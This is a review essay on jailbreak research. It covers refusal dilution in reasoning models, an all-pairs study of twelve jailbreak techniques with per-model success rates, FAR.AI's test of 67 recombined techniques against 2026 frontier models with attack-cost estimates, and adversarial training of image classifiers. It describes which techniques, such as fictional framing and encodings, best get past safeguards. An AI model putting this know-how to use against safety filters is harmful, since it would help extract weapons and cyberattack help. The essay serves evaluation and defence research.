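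The most careful experiment is in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025). They first found a pattern of internal activations that controls refusals in Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model. Removing it raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 11% to 91%. They then gave the model a puzzle together with a request and varied only the amount of puzzle reasoning that followed, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens (words or parts of words). As the reasoning got longer, the refusal pattern weakened for harmful requests but changed little for harmless ones. The model's attention to the harmful words also fell. gpt-oss-20b showed the same trend less strongly, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

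Zhao and colleagues call this refusal dilution. As in overload, harmless work weakens refusals, but the cause appears to be the amount of text between the request and the answer. The extra task given to gpt-oss-20b required only a short addition to the answer, and Shida and colleagues do not report that it made the model reason longer.

If models fail because they run out of reasoning, letting them reason more should help. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports that raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss models from low to high left the success rates of three other attacks largely unchanged. Zhao and colleagues got similar results on GPT-5-mini, where their attack succeeded on 72%, 76% and 68% of 50 requests at minimal, low and high effort. Shida and colleagues argue that extra reasoning cannot make up for overload. That would reconcile their explanation with these results, but it would also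 remove one of the easiest ways to test the explanation.

A better test would look at the reasoning gpt-oss-20b writes before it answers. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 requests, then five answers from each piece. Given the same reasoning, gpt-oss-20b almost always made the same choice between refusing and complying. If a combined attack works by overloading the model, the model should often reason without considering safety at all. If the attack works by misleading the model, the model should consider safety but reach the wrong conclusion. Shida and colleagues published none of the model's reasoning, but the model is open, so anyone could repeat their attack and check.

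## All pairs of twelve techniques: most combinations gain nothing

The studies that reported large gains had picked combinations that already looked promising. Bugnot and colleagues instead took twelve common techniques and tested all 132 ordered pairs on 520 harmful requests. Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of the pairs worked better than either technique alone. No pair did so on all three models.

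The models were deepseek-chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, all now several generations old. The researchers chose them because they refused plain harmful requests but didn't block every weak jailbreak. If a model blocked everything, the researchers couldn't tell whether one technique helped another.

### The techniques on their own

For each technique, a language model rewrote the request according to fixed instructions, and the target model answered the result. An attack succeeded if one classifier judged the answer unsafe and another judged that it did what the original request asked. These are the success rates:

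| Technique | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictional framing | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| False claims | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Flawed argument | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Role-play | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Planted examples | 7.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| Text completion | 6.7% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
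| Encryption | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Instruction override | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Odd characters | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |

Fictional framing, which puts the request inside a story, is far more effective than any other technique. Without it, the averages would fall to 7.3%, 9.8% and 3.4%. Role-play is similar, but it never got above 8.3%. Developers may have trained these models to resist personas but neglected stories.

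### Two tests for a pair

The researchers built each pair by passing the output of the first technique to the second. Because the second rewrite can erase the first, they began by having language models check whether both alterations were still recognisable in the final text. These checkers were right 91.67% of the time on 266 combined prompts that the researchers had labelled by hand. If their errors are independent, the verdicts on both techniques are right for about 84% of prompts.

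For each model, the researchers then dropped the pairs with fewer surviving prompts than the median, which was 134 of the 520 requests on DeepSeek. To pass the second test, a remaining pair had to succeed more often than each of its techniques alone. Even fewer pairs would have passed under the stricter independence baseline.

Bugnot and colleagues report that roughly half of the pairs failed to preserve both techniques, but this mostly reflects their choice of cut-off, because a cut at the median removes about half of the pairs whatever the data look like. The cut-off also affects the headline result of 5% to 14%, which is a share of all 132 pairs, or about 7 to 18 pairs. Only about 66 pairs reached the second test, and roughly 10% to 28% of those passed.

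### Interference and order

Some techniques erase others. When a rewrite with odd characters came first, most pairs produced no prompts in which both techniques survived, presumably because the next rewriting model converted the odd characters back into ordinary text. Encryption followed by paraphrasing failed in a similar way. False claims survived alongside the other technique much more often, in about 420 of 520 prompts on average, probably because they add statements to a request without changing its letters.

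This kind of interference happens before the prompt reaches the target model, so it is weak evidence about safety training. An attacker can also avoid it, for example by encrypting the text last. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* describes an attack that uses only reversible encodings, so a program can apply a long chain of them without losing a step. The scheme that Timm and colleagues use can also put different techniques in different parts of the input, such as a persona in the system instruction and an encoded request in the user's message.

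Other pairs failed even when both alterations survived the rewriting. Bugnot and colleagues combined an instruction override, which tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, with odd characters, translation, encryption or paraphrasing. Both alterations survived in an average of 338 prompts, but only 0.76% of the attacks succeeded. Used alone, the better technique in each of these pairs succeeded about 5% of the time on average across the three models. The override therefore probably made the attacks less successful, perhaps because it is a familiar sign of a jailbreak.

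The order of the two techniques matters in both kinds of failure, and the study counts the two orders of a pair separately. An attacker would use whichever order works better. The share of the 66 unordered pairs that work in at least one order could therefore be up to twice the reported share.

### Why fictional framing looks like an amplifier

Adding fictional framing after false claims, a flawed argument, privilege escalation or translation led to higher success rates than using those techniques alone. Bugnot and colleagues describe fictional framing as an amplifier for weaker techniques. But the pairs consistently did worse than fictional framing alone, and putting the fictional framing first lowered their success rates further.

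Suppose a weak technique succeeds 10% of the time, fictional framing 50%, and the pair 35%. The pair is 25 points better than the weak technique but 15 points worse than fictional framing alone, so an attacker would do best to drop the weak technique. Fictional framing probably accounts for most of the pair's successes, while the weak technique makes the story less coherent or the request look more suspicious.

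The paper is inconsistent about which pairs improve on single techniques. One table marks false claims followed by fictional framing as a gain on all three models, apparently because it compares the pair only with its first technique, but the text says no pair improved on all three. The discussion also gives fictional framing followed by false claims as an example of synergy, although the results section says that pairs beginning with fictional framing generally did worse than fictional framing alone. The results section is more reliable because it uses both baselines.

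Planted examples are a better candidate for real synergy. On DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the successful pairs included some that added planted examples after false claims, a flawed argument or translation. This pattern is less likely to be due to chance because it recurs with several techniques and on two models, but it did not appear on GPT-4 Turbo.

### How far to trust the count

The success rate for a pair covers only the requests on which both alterations survived, but the rate for a single technique covers all 520. This can make a pair appear synergistic when it isn't. For example, a technique might succeed on 52 of 520 requests, or 10%, and a pair's alterations might both survive on 140 of them. If those 140 happen to be easy requests, the technique alone might succeed on 35 of them, or 25%. A pair that succeeds on 30 of the 140, or 21%, would pass the test even though it did worse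 than the technique alone on the same requests.

The error could also count against the pairs if the surviving requests were unusually hard. But one part of the bias clearly favours the pairs, because the single rates include any requests that the rewriting model failed to alter properly, while the pair rates exclude them. Recalculating the single rates on the matching requests would fix most of this without new experiments.

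Another problem is that some of the successful pairs may well be flukes, because the researchers made many comparisons without a significance test. Suppose a technique truly succeeds 10% of the time and a pair containing it only 7%. With 134 requests for the pair and 520 for the technique, the pair would still score higher about one time in eight. If all sixty-six pairs were like this, about eight would appear successful by chance. The researchers found between 7 and 18 successful pairs per model.

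The finding that most pairs gain nothing is better supported. If pairs typically worked as well as the better of their two techniques, nearly half of the 66 would have beaten that technique by chance. Far fewer did, so most pairs really were worse than their better technique, unless the surviving requests were much harder than the rest.

The judge can also distort the comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a measured success rate includes both the real successes that the judge correctly identifies and the failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If a technique produces answers that the judge tends to misclassify, its measured rate changes even though the model is no more or less safe. In their example, two systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and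 46%.

Translated and garbled answers are especially easy to misjudge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured a 96.0% success rate for attacks in less common languages when a program looked for keywords in the answers, and 2.7% when a language model scored them. Bugnot and colleagues used language models as judges, and their safety classifier agreed with human labels 94.35% of the time on a separate dataset. Oddly, they found that encryption succeeded 17.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that could not decode the encoded requests in the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues. An easier code, a newer version of the model, or mistakes by the judges could explain this.

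### The average pair and the best pair

Bugnot and colleagues conclude that current models are broadly resilient to simple two-step combinations. That conclusion describes the average pair, but an attacker needs only one pair that works.

A low average success rate across many attacks can look reassuring even when a few of them work well. Maple and colleagues tested 36 versions of an encoding attack on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The versions succeeded on an average of 2.7% of requests and the best on 17%, but at least one version worked on 43%. On Mistral-7B, the average was 15.9% and the best was 81%, and for every request at least one version worked. Similarly, in *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026), random combinations of text and image techniques succeeded on 94% of requests within a few tries, although some of the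 components never worked on GPT-5.

Repetition alone can also be effective. A request that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted as harmful. Bugnot and colleagues did not compare the 132 pairs with 132 attempts using the best single technique. The highest of 132 measured success rates is also partly luck, so anyone who picks the best pair needs to retest it on new requests.

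The synergy test is a poor measure of how dangerous a pair is. On GPT-4 Turbo, odd characters and the instruction override each scored 0.0%, so a single success would have been enough for the two together to count as synergistic. A pair with fictional framing would have failed the test at 45%, because fictional framing alone worked on nearly half of the requests. That success rate is also hard to reconcile with calling the model resilient.

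The test also doesn't show whether patching individual techniques would protect against their combinations. On GPT-4 Turbo, fictional framing alone succeeds 46.6% of the time, so a pair that combined it with translation and succeeded 30% of the time would fail the test. But if a patch then stopped fictional framing only in untranslated prompts, that pair would be one of the best attacks available. Most pairs gained nothing over the best single technique partly because that technique still worked.

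*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who always picks the combination that the defence handles worst. The defender has a limited budget *c*, and one unit fully stops one combination for one harmful goal. If protection never carries over between combinations, the defender's best plan is to spread the budget evenly. The attacker then succeeds with probability 1 − *c*/*N*, where *N* is the number of combinations. With twelve units, the defender could stop all twelve techniques when each is used alone. The attacker would succeed 82% of the time if the same budget were spread over the 66 unordered pairs, and 95% of the time if it were spread over the 220 triples.

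Those figures are a worst case. The general version of the model allows protection to carry over, and only experiments can show how much it does. The formula also assumes that every attack the defence misses gives the attacker a useful answer. The all-pairs results suggest that many combinations would not give one, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that answers can become less useful as combinations get longer.

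### Adaptive attackers and newer models

The attacker in the all-pairs study was deliberately simple. It used two techniques in a fixed order and did not react to refusals. The researchers stopped at two steps because three would have required 1,320 ordered chains for each request. They expect longer or adaptive chains to do better, so their results are a lower bound on the threat.

Real attackers can drop techniques that fail and build on those that work. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed obfuscation almost never worked, while the strongest adaptive search succeeded on 11.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 6.1% of requests to Fable 5. For one adaptive attack on Fable 5, 247 of the 477 successes came at the first step, so choosing a good opening mattered more than long refinement.

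Nobody seems to have repeated the all-pairs test on newer models. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) has the closest experiment. It splits role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions, and tests all eight ways of including or omitting these parts on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each version used the same requests and the same wording for the parts it included. This avoids both the erased techniques and the mismatched rates of the earlier study.

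Here the parts did strengthen each other, as both the scenario and the closing instructions had a larger effect when the other was present. Combining the two raised harmful compliance by an average of 38.4 percentage points over the closing instructions alone and 53.7 points over the scenario alone. Adding the persona raised it by a further 12.4 points.

These results probably differ from those of the all-pairs study because the combinations were made differently. Chowdhury and colleagues took apart prompts that they had written as wholes, so each part may have been incomplete without the others. The all-pairs study instead put two complete attacks into one text, without selecting pairs that suited each other. Combining techniques from a single family can help or hurt. In *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) paired different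 kinds of persuasion in tests with DeepSeek-R1. Some pairs worked better than their parts, while in others the two kinds interfered with each other.

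## Sixty-seven techniques recombined against the leading models of 2026

The all-pairs study combined only two techniques at a time, and the models it used are now old. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran a larger test for FAR.AI on the leading models of that summer, using attacks that could combine many techniques. Hundreds of their 1,500 combinations worked reliably on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none did on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

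### How FAR.AI built and tested the attacks

The researchers adapted most of the 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums. They sorted them by the part each plays in an attack:

- The 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for example inside a role-play or an unfinished document. Each can work as an attack on its own.
- The 21 augmentations add something else, such as a persona, planted examples or an appeal to authority.
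- The 17 transformations change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image.
- The 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

An attack has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and possibly a follow-up. Timm and colleagues call a fully specified attack a variant. There are more than 100 million valid variants, so they tested two samples. A program drew 1,000 variants at random, spread evenly over the core strategies. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, put together another 500 with the same even spread. The red-teamer chose additions that tend to work in practice, but did not tailor them to any one model or domain.

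The test used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of each set asked for technical information with little legitimate use and stated no purpose, and the other half were openly harmful. To save money, the researchers first tried each variant on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. The remaining variants had to work on at least half of 24 new requests, and then on at least 54 of the full 72, or 75%. A variant that passed this last stage in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak. The first stage probably discarded few of these, since a variant with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of passing it.

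An answer counted as a success only if three automated judges agreed that it was compliant, relevant and detailed enough to be harmful. The researchers labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the judges had accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The 75% threshold is therefore stricter than it looks. If the judges missed successes equally often for every variant, a variant that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count.

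### Hundreds of universal jailbreaks, or none

These are the numbers of universal jailbreaks in each sample:

| Model | Random sample (1,000) | Expert sample (500) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had no universal jailbreaks either.

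The raw counts understate how much the expert helped, because the expert sample was half the size of the random one. A variant from the expert was 12 times as likely to be universal on Grok as a random one, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. As in the all-pairs study, the average combination is a poor guide to what a selective attacker can do. Many of the expert's jailbreaks also worked in three or more domains, while most of the random ones worked in only one.

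Part of this gap comes from counting with a threshold. A variant that works on 76% of requests counts as a universal jailbreak but one that works on 74% does not, so a modest improvement to many variants can multiply the number of universal jailbreaks.

### Experts strengthened attacks on existing weak points

Timm and colleagues also compared average success rates, which do not depend on the threshold. They ranked the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini twice, first by the random variants' average success rate and then by that of the expert's variants. The two rankings were almost the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical. They conclude that the expert sharpened attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed, rather than uncovering a different kind.

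To see how the expert did this, the researchers calculated each technique's marginal lift, which is the average success rate of the random variants that include the technique minus the average for those that don't. The expert relied on a small set of techniques with positive lift. Random search also used techniques with little or negative lift, and some of these presumably caused attacks to fail, much as the instruction override seems to have done in the all-pairs study. Some techniques had positive lift in every domain on both models, while others helped in some domains and hurt in others.

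If the conclusion is right, a developer can find its weakest domains with a cheap automated search, without an expert. The correlation supports this practical point well. It is weaker evidence that the two samples exploited the same flaws, because almost any two sets of attacks would do better where safeguards are weaker. The expert's jailbreaks could have exploited quite different flaws from the automated search in each domain and still produced the same ranking.

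### No results for single techniques

A core strategy can run without any of the 21 augmentations, but Timm and colleagues report no such tests, and their random draws would almost never have left out all 21 at once. As their only baseline, they sent each plain harmful request to each model ten times. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once for 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol for one each, and Claude Fable 5 for none.

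The combinations therefore did far better than undisguised requests on Grok and Gemini, but these results don't show whether they did better than the best single technique. It is also unclear whether SpaceXAI and Google had patched many of the individual techniques and remained vulnerable to combinations, or had patched few.

Marginal lift fills only part of this gap. A positive lift means that a technique helps on average when an attacker adds it to others, but lift does not measure synergy. Suppose technique A raises the success rate by ten points when technique B is present and lowers it by ten points when B is absent. If B is present half the time, A has zero lift even though the two techniques strongly reinforce each other.

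The existing data might be enough to look for synergy. If the program switched each augmentation on half of the time, then for any pair, about 250 of the 1,000 random variants contain both augmentations, about 250 contain only the first, about 250 contain only the second, and about 250 contain neither. Researchers could compare these four groups for each of the 210 pairs. Timm and colleagues have not published such an analysis.

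### The statistics of finding none

Claude Fable 5 could still have universal jailbreaks even though 1,000 random draws found none. If a share *p* of all variants is universal, the chance that every draw misses is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. After *n* draws without a success, the limit is roughly 3/*n* (the rule of three). In a space of 100 million variants, the result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

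The limit is much looser for any single core strategy. Each of the 23 appeared in only 43 or 44 random variants, so its limit is about 6.7%. If one in fifteen combinations using a particular core strategy were a universal jailbreak, the random search would have had a 5% chance of finding none of them.

The expert's 500 failures are further evidence, but they should not be added to the random draws because the expert did not choose at random. On their own, they give a limit of 0.6% for the kind of variants the expert would choose. On Grok, such variants were 12 times as likely to be universal as random ones. If the same ratio held for Claude Fable 5, the limit for random variants would be about 0.05%, or 50,000 in 100 million. But choices that help against a weak model may not help equally against a strong one.

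Mistakes by the judges probably don't explain the zeros. Human reviewers read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.7, and found no successful jailbreaks after rechecking the disputed cases. The reasoning settings don't explain the zeros either. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used medium reasoning in the first stage, and Timm and colleagues say that less reasoning generally makes a model easier to jailbreak.

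The threshold for calling an attack universal matters more. An attack that worked on 70% of the requests about explosives would not count, and neither would one that reliably produced the answer to a single dangerous question, even though an attacker may need only that answer.

The test also left out dynamic attacks, which keep changing a prompt based on the model's responses until something works. Timm and colleagues excluded them because running them across so many variants and requests would have cost too much. They say dynamic attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, so the omission matters most for the two models with no universal jailbreaks. In the red-team study described earlier, adaptive search obtained some harmful answers from Claude Fable 5. Davies reported in 2025 that the AI Security Institute had jailbroken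 every leading system it had tested, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not exist yet.

### From a count to a price

FAR.AI's headline figure is the cost of finding one universal jailbreak. The basic calculation divides the money spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gives about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies that the two searches cost roughly $3,700 and $5,000.

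Timm and colleagues also made a more detailed estimate for an attacker who stops at the first universal jailbreak. This attacker picks variants at random and tries each on eight requests. If at least four work, the attacker continues to 103 requests to confirm that the variant is universal. With that many requests, a variant that works 85% of the time has an 80% chance of passing, and one that works exactly 75% of the time has only a 5% chance. If a share *s* of variants passes the first check, the attacker needs an average of 8 + 95*s* requests per variant. The expected cost is then:

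price per request × requests per variant × variants tried before one succeeds × redundancy factor

For example, suppose a request costs 5 cents, 10% of variants pass the first check and one variant in 20 is universal. The attacker needs 17.5 requests per variant and tries 20 variants, which costs $17.50. A redundancy factor of 2 would double this to $35.

The redundancy factor accounts for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. The researchers measure how many techniques each pair of variants shares and raise the estimated cost when the successful variants are very similar. This adjustment is questionable for an attacker who searches at random. If 63 of 1,000 variants are universal, such an attacker needs about 16 attempts on average, whether or not the 63 are near-copies. Redundancy matters more to the developer, who might stop 63 near-copies with one patch but could need many patches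 for 63 unrelated jailbreaks.

With this method, the costs range from $102 to $206 in the four domains where Grok 4.5 had universal jailbreaks, and from $307 to $581 in the four where Gemini 3.1 Pro did. In domains without any, the formula would give an infinite cost, so the researchers use the rule of three and calculate as if about three variants had succeeded. They write that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but this is a lower bound on the average cost, and some attackers would spend less. If 0.3% of variants were universal, about one attacker in four would find one within the first 100.

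The $14,200 figure is also rough. It ignores price differences between models, and it is the same whether an attacker sends all 103 requests for every variant or drops the variants that fail a first check of eight requests. Ruling out a failing variant after eight requests should cost about a thirteenth as much as sending all 103.

This affects FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking the models varies more than a hundredfold. The bound is about 245 times Grok 4.5's headline cost. Without the first check, Grok's median cost across the five domains is $925, and the bound is only 15 times that. The ranking is more trustworthy than the prices because the order of the models stays the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

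The costs for individual domains are even less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement of the results, lists a cost of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain. The more detailed method gives $206, the highest of Grok's four finite costs. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but no variant was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### Biology, and the change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

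Biology was the one domain in which no model had a universal jailbreak in the final round. It was also the domain in which the companies' systems were most likely to block a plain harmful request before the model started to answer. The table gives these blocking rates for the two vulnerable models, averaged over both kinds of request, with the costs from the more detailed method:

| Domain | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost |
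| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Biological | 82% | None found | 99% | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

The pattern extends to the other two models. Anthropic's system blocked every plain request to Claude Fable 5 in all five domains. OpenAI's system blocked about 90% of the biological requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and 88% of the cyber requests. Of the twenty combinations of model and domain, the nine with blocking rates above 80% had no universal jailbreak, while eight of the other eleven had one. The three exceptions were GPT-5.6 Sol on chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, and explosives, where it must have had some other effective defence.

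This is only indirect evidence, because a filter that blocks plain requests may not recognise disguised ones. But it suggests that the strongest protection came from filters that respond to the subject of a request, which would work against many disguises at once.

Timm and colleagues tested two versions of Grok, first 4.3 and then 4.5 about two weeks later. In biology, the expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall.

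The drop in biology is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, all ten changes would go in the same direction about once in 500 times. However, that calculation treats the ten jailbreaks as unrelated, and they may have shared a single weakness.

Only the biology results improved. The variants used the same disguises in every domain, so a patch against particular techniques should have lowered the counts in the other domains too. SpaceXAI more likely changed how its system handles biological requests, and the 82% blocking rate for Grok 4.5 fits this explanation. But there is no equivalent figure for Grok 4.3, and the two versions may differ in many other ways. Other developers also seem to protect biology first. Davies reported that experts needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes to get other harmful content.

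If this explanation is right, a patch for one subject stopped every tested combination of techniques on that subject but didn't protect other subjects, so an attacker could still use much the same techniques to ask about explosives.

### The Minimal Standard and newer models

FAR.AI published the test together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires a model's safeguards to stop all known or easily discoverable versions of these jailbreaks from reliably producing harmful help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, but that a model that fails it lacks defences other developers have already publicly described and deployed.

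They advise developers to test combinations of techniques as well as individual jailbreak prompts, including attacks that use several languages, images or more than one message. When red-teamers find a new jailbreak, the developer should turn it into a reusable template and include it in future tests. They also recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering requests and answers independently, and training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's.

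Timm and colleagues also expect that developers can easily patch weaknesses that an automated search finds easily, because the same tools could generate millions of attacks to train on. They did not test this. A fair test would have to hold out some combinations from training, and preferably some whole techniques.

A developer could also meet the standard by blocking every conversation about chemistry, because the leaderboard doesn't include harmless requests to measure over-refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of 56 models that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones on the same subjects. The index also includes a test of common jailbreak techniques, and later versions are due to add more sophisticated attacks.

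Other organisations have tested some of the models released since July. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low, but they are not comparable with FAR.AI's zeros, which count only universal jailbreaks. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker who made 50 of them at 1.4% each would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

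Grok also seems to have improved. In July, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. In F5 Labs' later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 scored 93.31.

Some newer models remain vulnerable to much simpler attacks. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) used one technique to raise the model's rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%, so an attacker would not have needed to combine techniques.

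## Image classifiers trained against several kinds of perturbation

In most jailbreak studies, researchers have to guess what a developer has patched, but image classifiers are small enough for university researchers to train many copies. Since 2019, several teams have trained classifiers against individual kinds of attack or against several at once, then tested them on combinations. No team trained all three copies that a full test needs, but two experiments together include all three.

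### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

An image classifier sorts pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can often make it choose the wrong category by altering the picture so slightly that a person would still see a cat. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes adversarial training as a problem in two parts:

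min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) from *D* of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image from the data *D*, *y* is its correct label, *θ* stands for the classifier's weights, and *δ* is a perturbation from the set *S* that the attacker may use. The loss *L* grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Inside the brackets, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss on the image. Training then adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the data.

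Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a step lands outside *S*, the method moves the result back into *S* before taking the next step. The classifier then trains on the altered image with its correct label.

Training offers no guarantee against perturbations outside *S*, so the choice of *S* matters a great deal. The main kinds are:

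- Spread noise (written ℓ∞) can change every pixel, but each only a little.
- Concentrated noise (ℓ1) has a limit on the sum of all the changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot.
- Intermediate noise (ℓ2) has a limit on the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- Spatial perturbations rotate or shift the picture.
- Semantic perturbations alter properties such as hue, brightness or contrast.

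Researchers in this field usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under attack. Unlike with attack success rates, a higher number means a better defense.

### Union and composition

An attacker can use two kinds of perturbation against a classifier in two ways. Under a union, the attacker picks one kind for each image, so *S* becomes *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂. The classifier has to withstand each kind separately, as a chat model does when an attacker tries one jailbreak technique after another. Under a composition, the attacker applies one perturbation to the result of another, like putting an encoded request inside a role-play. *Position* (2024) argues that both are more realistic for security than average accuracy across attacks, because an attacker will keep using any weakness that works.

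When a classifier is trained on a union of perturbation types, each perturbed training image contains only one type. Testing the classifier on a composition of those types is the image version of testing whether patches for individual jailbreak techniques protect against their combinations.

### Mixtures that share one budget

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, ran this test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained some classifiers against one kind of perturbation and others against two or more, using whichever did the most damage to each image.

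Their mixed attack divides a single budget between two kinds. A share *β* of the permitted strength goes to one and 1 − *β* to the other, so a mixture might use 30% of the permitted rotation and 70% of the permitted noise. These are the robust accuracies on 1,000 test images ("rotation" includes small shifts):

| Data and pair | Trained on one kind, tested on either | Trained on both, tested on either | Trained on both, tested on mixtures |
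| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST: spread noise, rotation | 0.2% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10: spread noise, rotation | 8.7% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10: spread noise, concentrated noise | 53.1% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The first column of results gives the accuracy of the better of the two classifiers trained on a single kind of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh did not test these classifiers on mixtures. An attacker who can mix perturbations can also use the whole budget on one kind, so the classifiers' accuracy against mixtures could be no higher than the figures shown. Classifiers without adversarial training scored 0% against all three unions.

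Training on the two kinds of perturbation separately gave a good deal of protection against mixtures. Mixing removed about a quarter of the robust accuracy in the first row, 15% in the second and 5% in the third. No classifier was trained on the mixtures, so we can't tell how much of that loss such training would have prevented.

Tramèr and Boneh explain the differences using a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and chooses a category from the total. Noise can lower this total by an amount proportional to its budget. If spread noise at full strength can lower the total by 10 and concentrated noise by 8, then half of each lowers it by 9, which is worse for the attacker than spread noise alone. Large networks behave almost linearly for small changes to an image, which fits the small drop in the third row. Tramèr and Boneh also prove that a mixture of rotation and noise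 can do more damage than either alone at full strength, even to a linear classifier. This is probably because half of the permitted rotation can do more than half of the damage of the full rotation.

Training on two kinds of noise also weakened protection against each one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against spread noise was 71.0% for the classifier trained on it alone and 65.7% for the one trained on both kinds. Adding the second kind barely changed accuracy on unaltered images, which was 95.7% without adversarial training, 92.0% and 90.8% after training on one kind, and 91.2% after training on both.

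Tramèr and Boneh analyze a simple artificial task in which each example has one reliable feature and many weak ones. Concentrated noise can reverse the reliable feature, and spread noise can reverse all the weak ones. They prove that any classifier's accuracies against these two perturbations add up to 100%. A gain against one is therefore an equal loss against the other, and the average is no better than guessing between the two categories. The trade-off was much milder on real photographs.

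### Better training against a union

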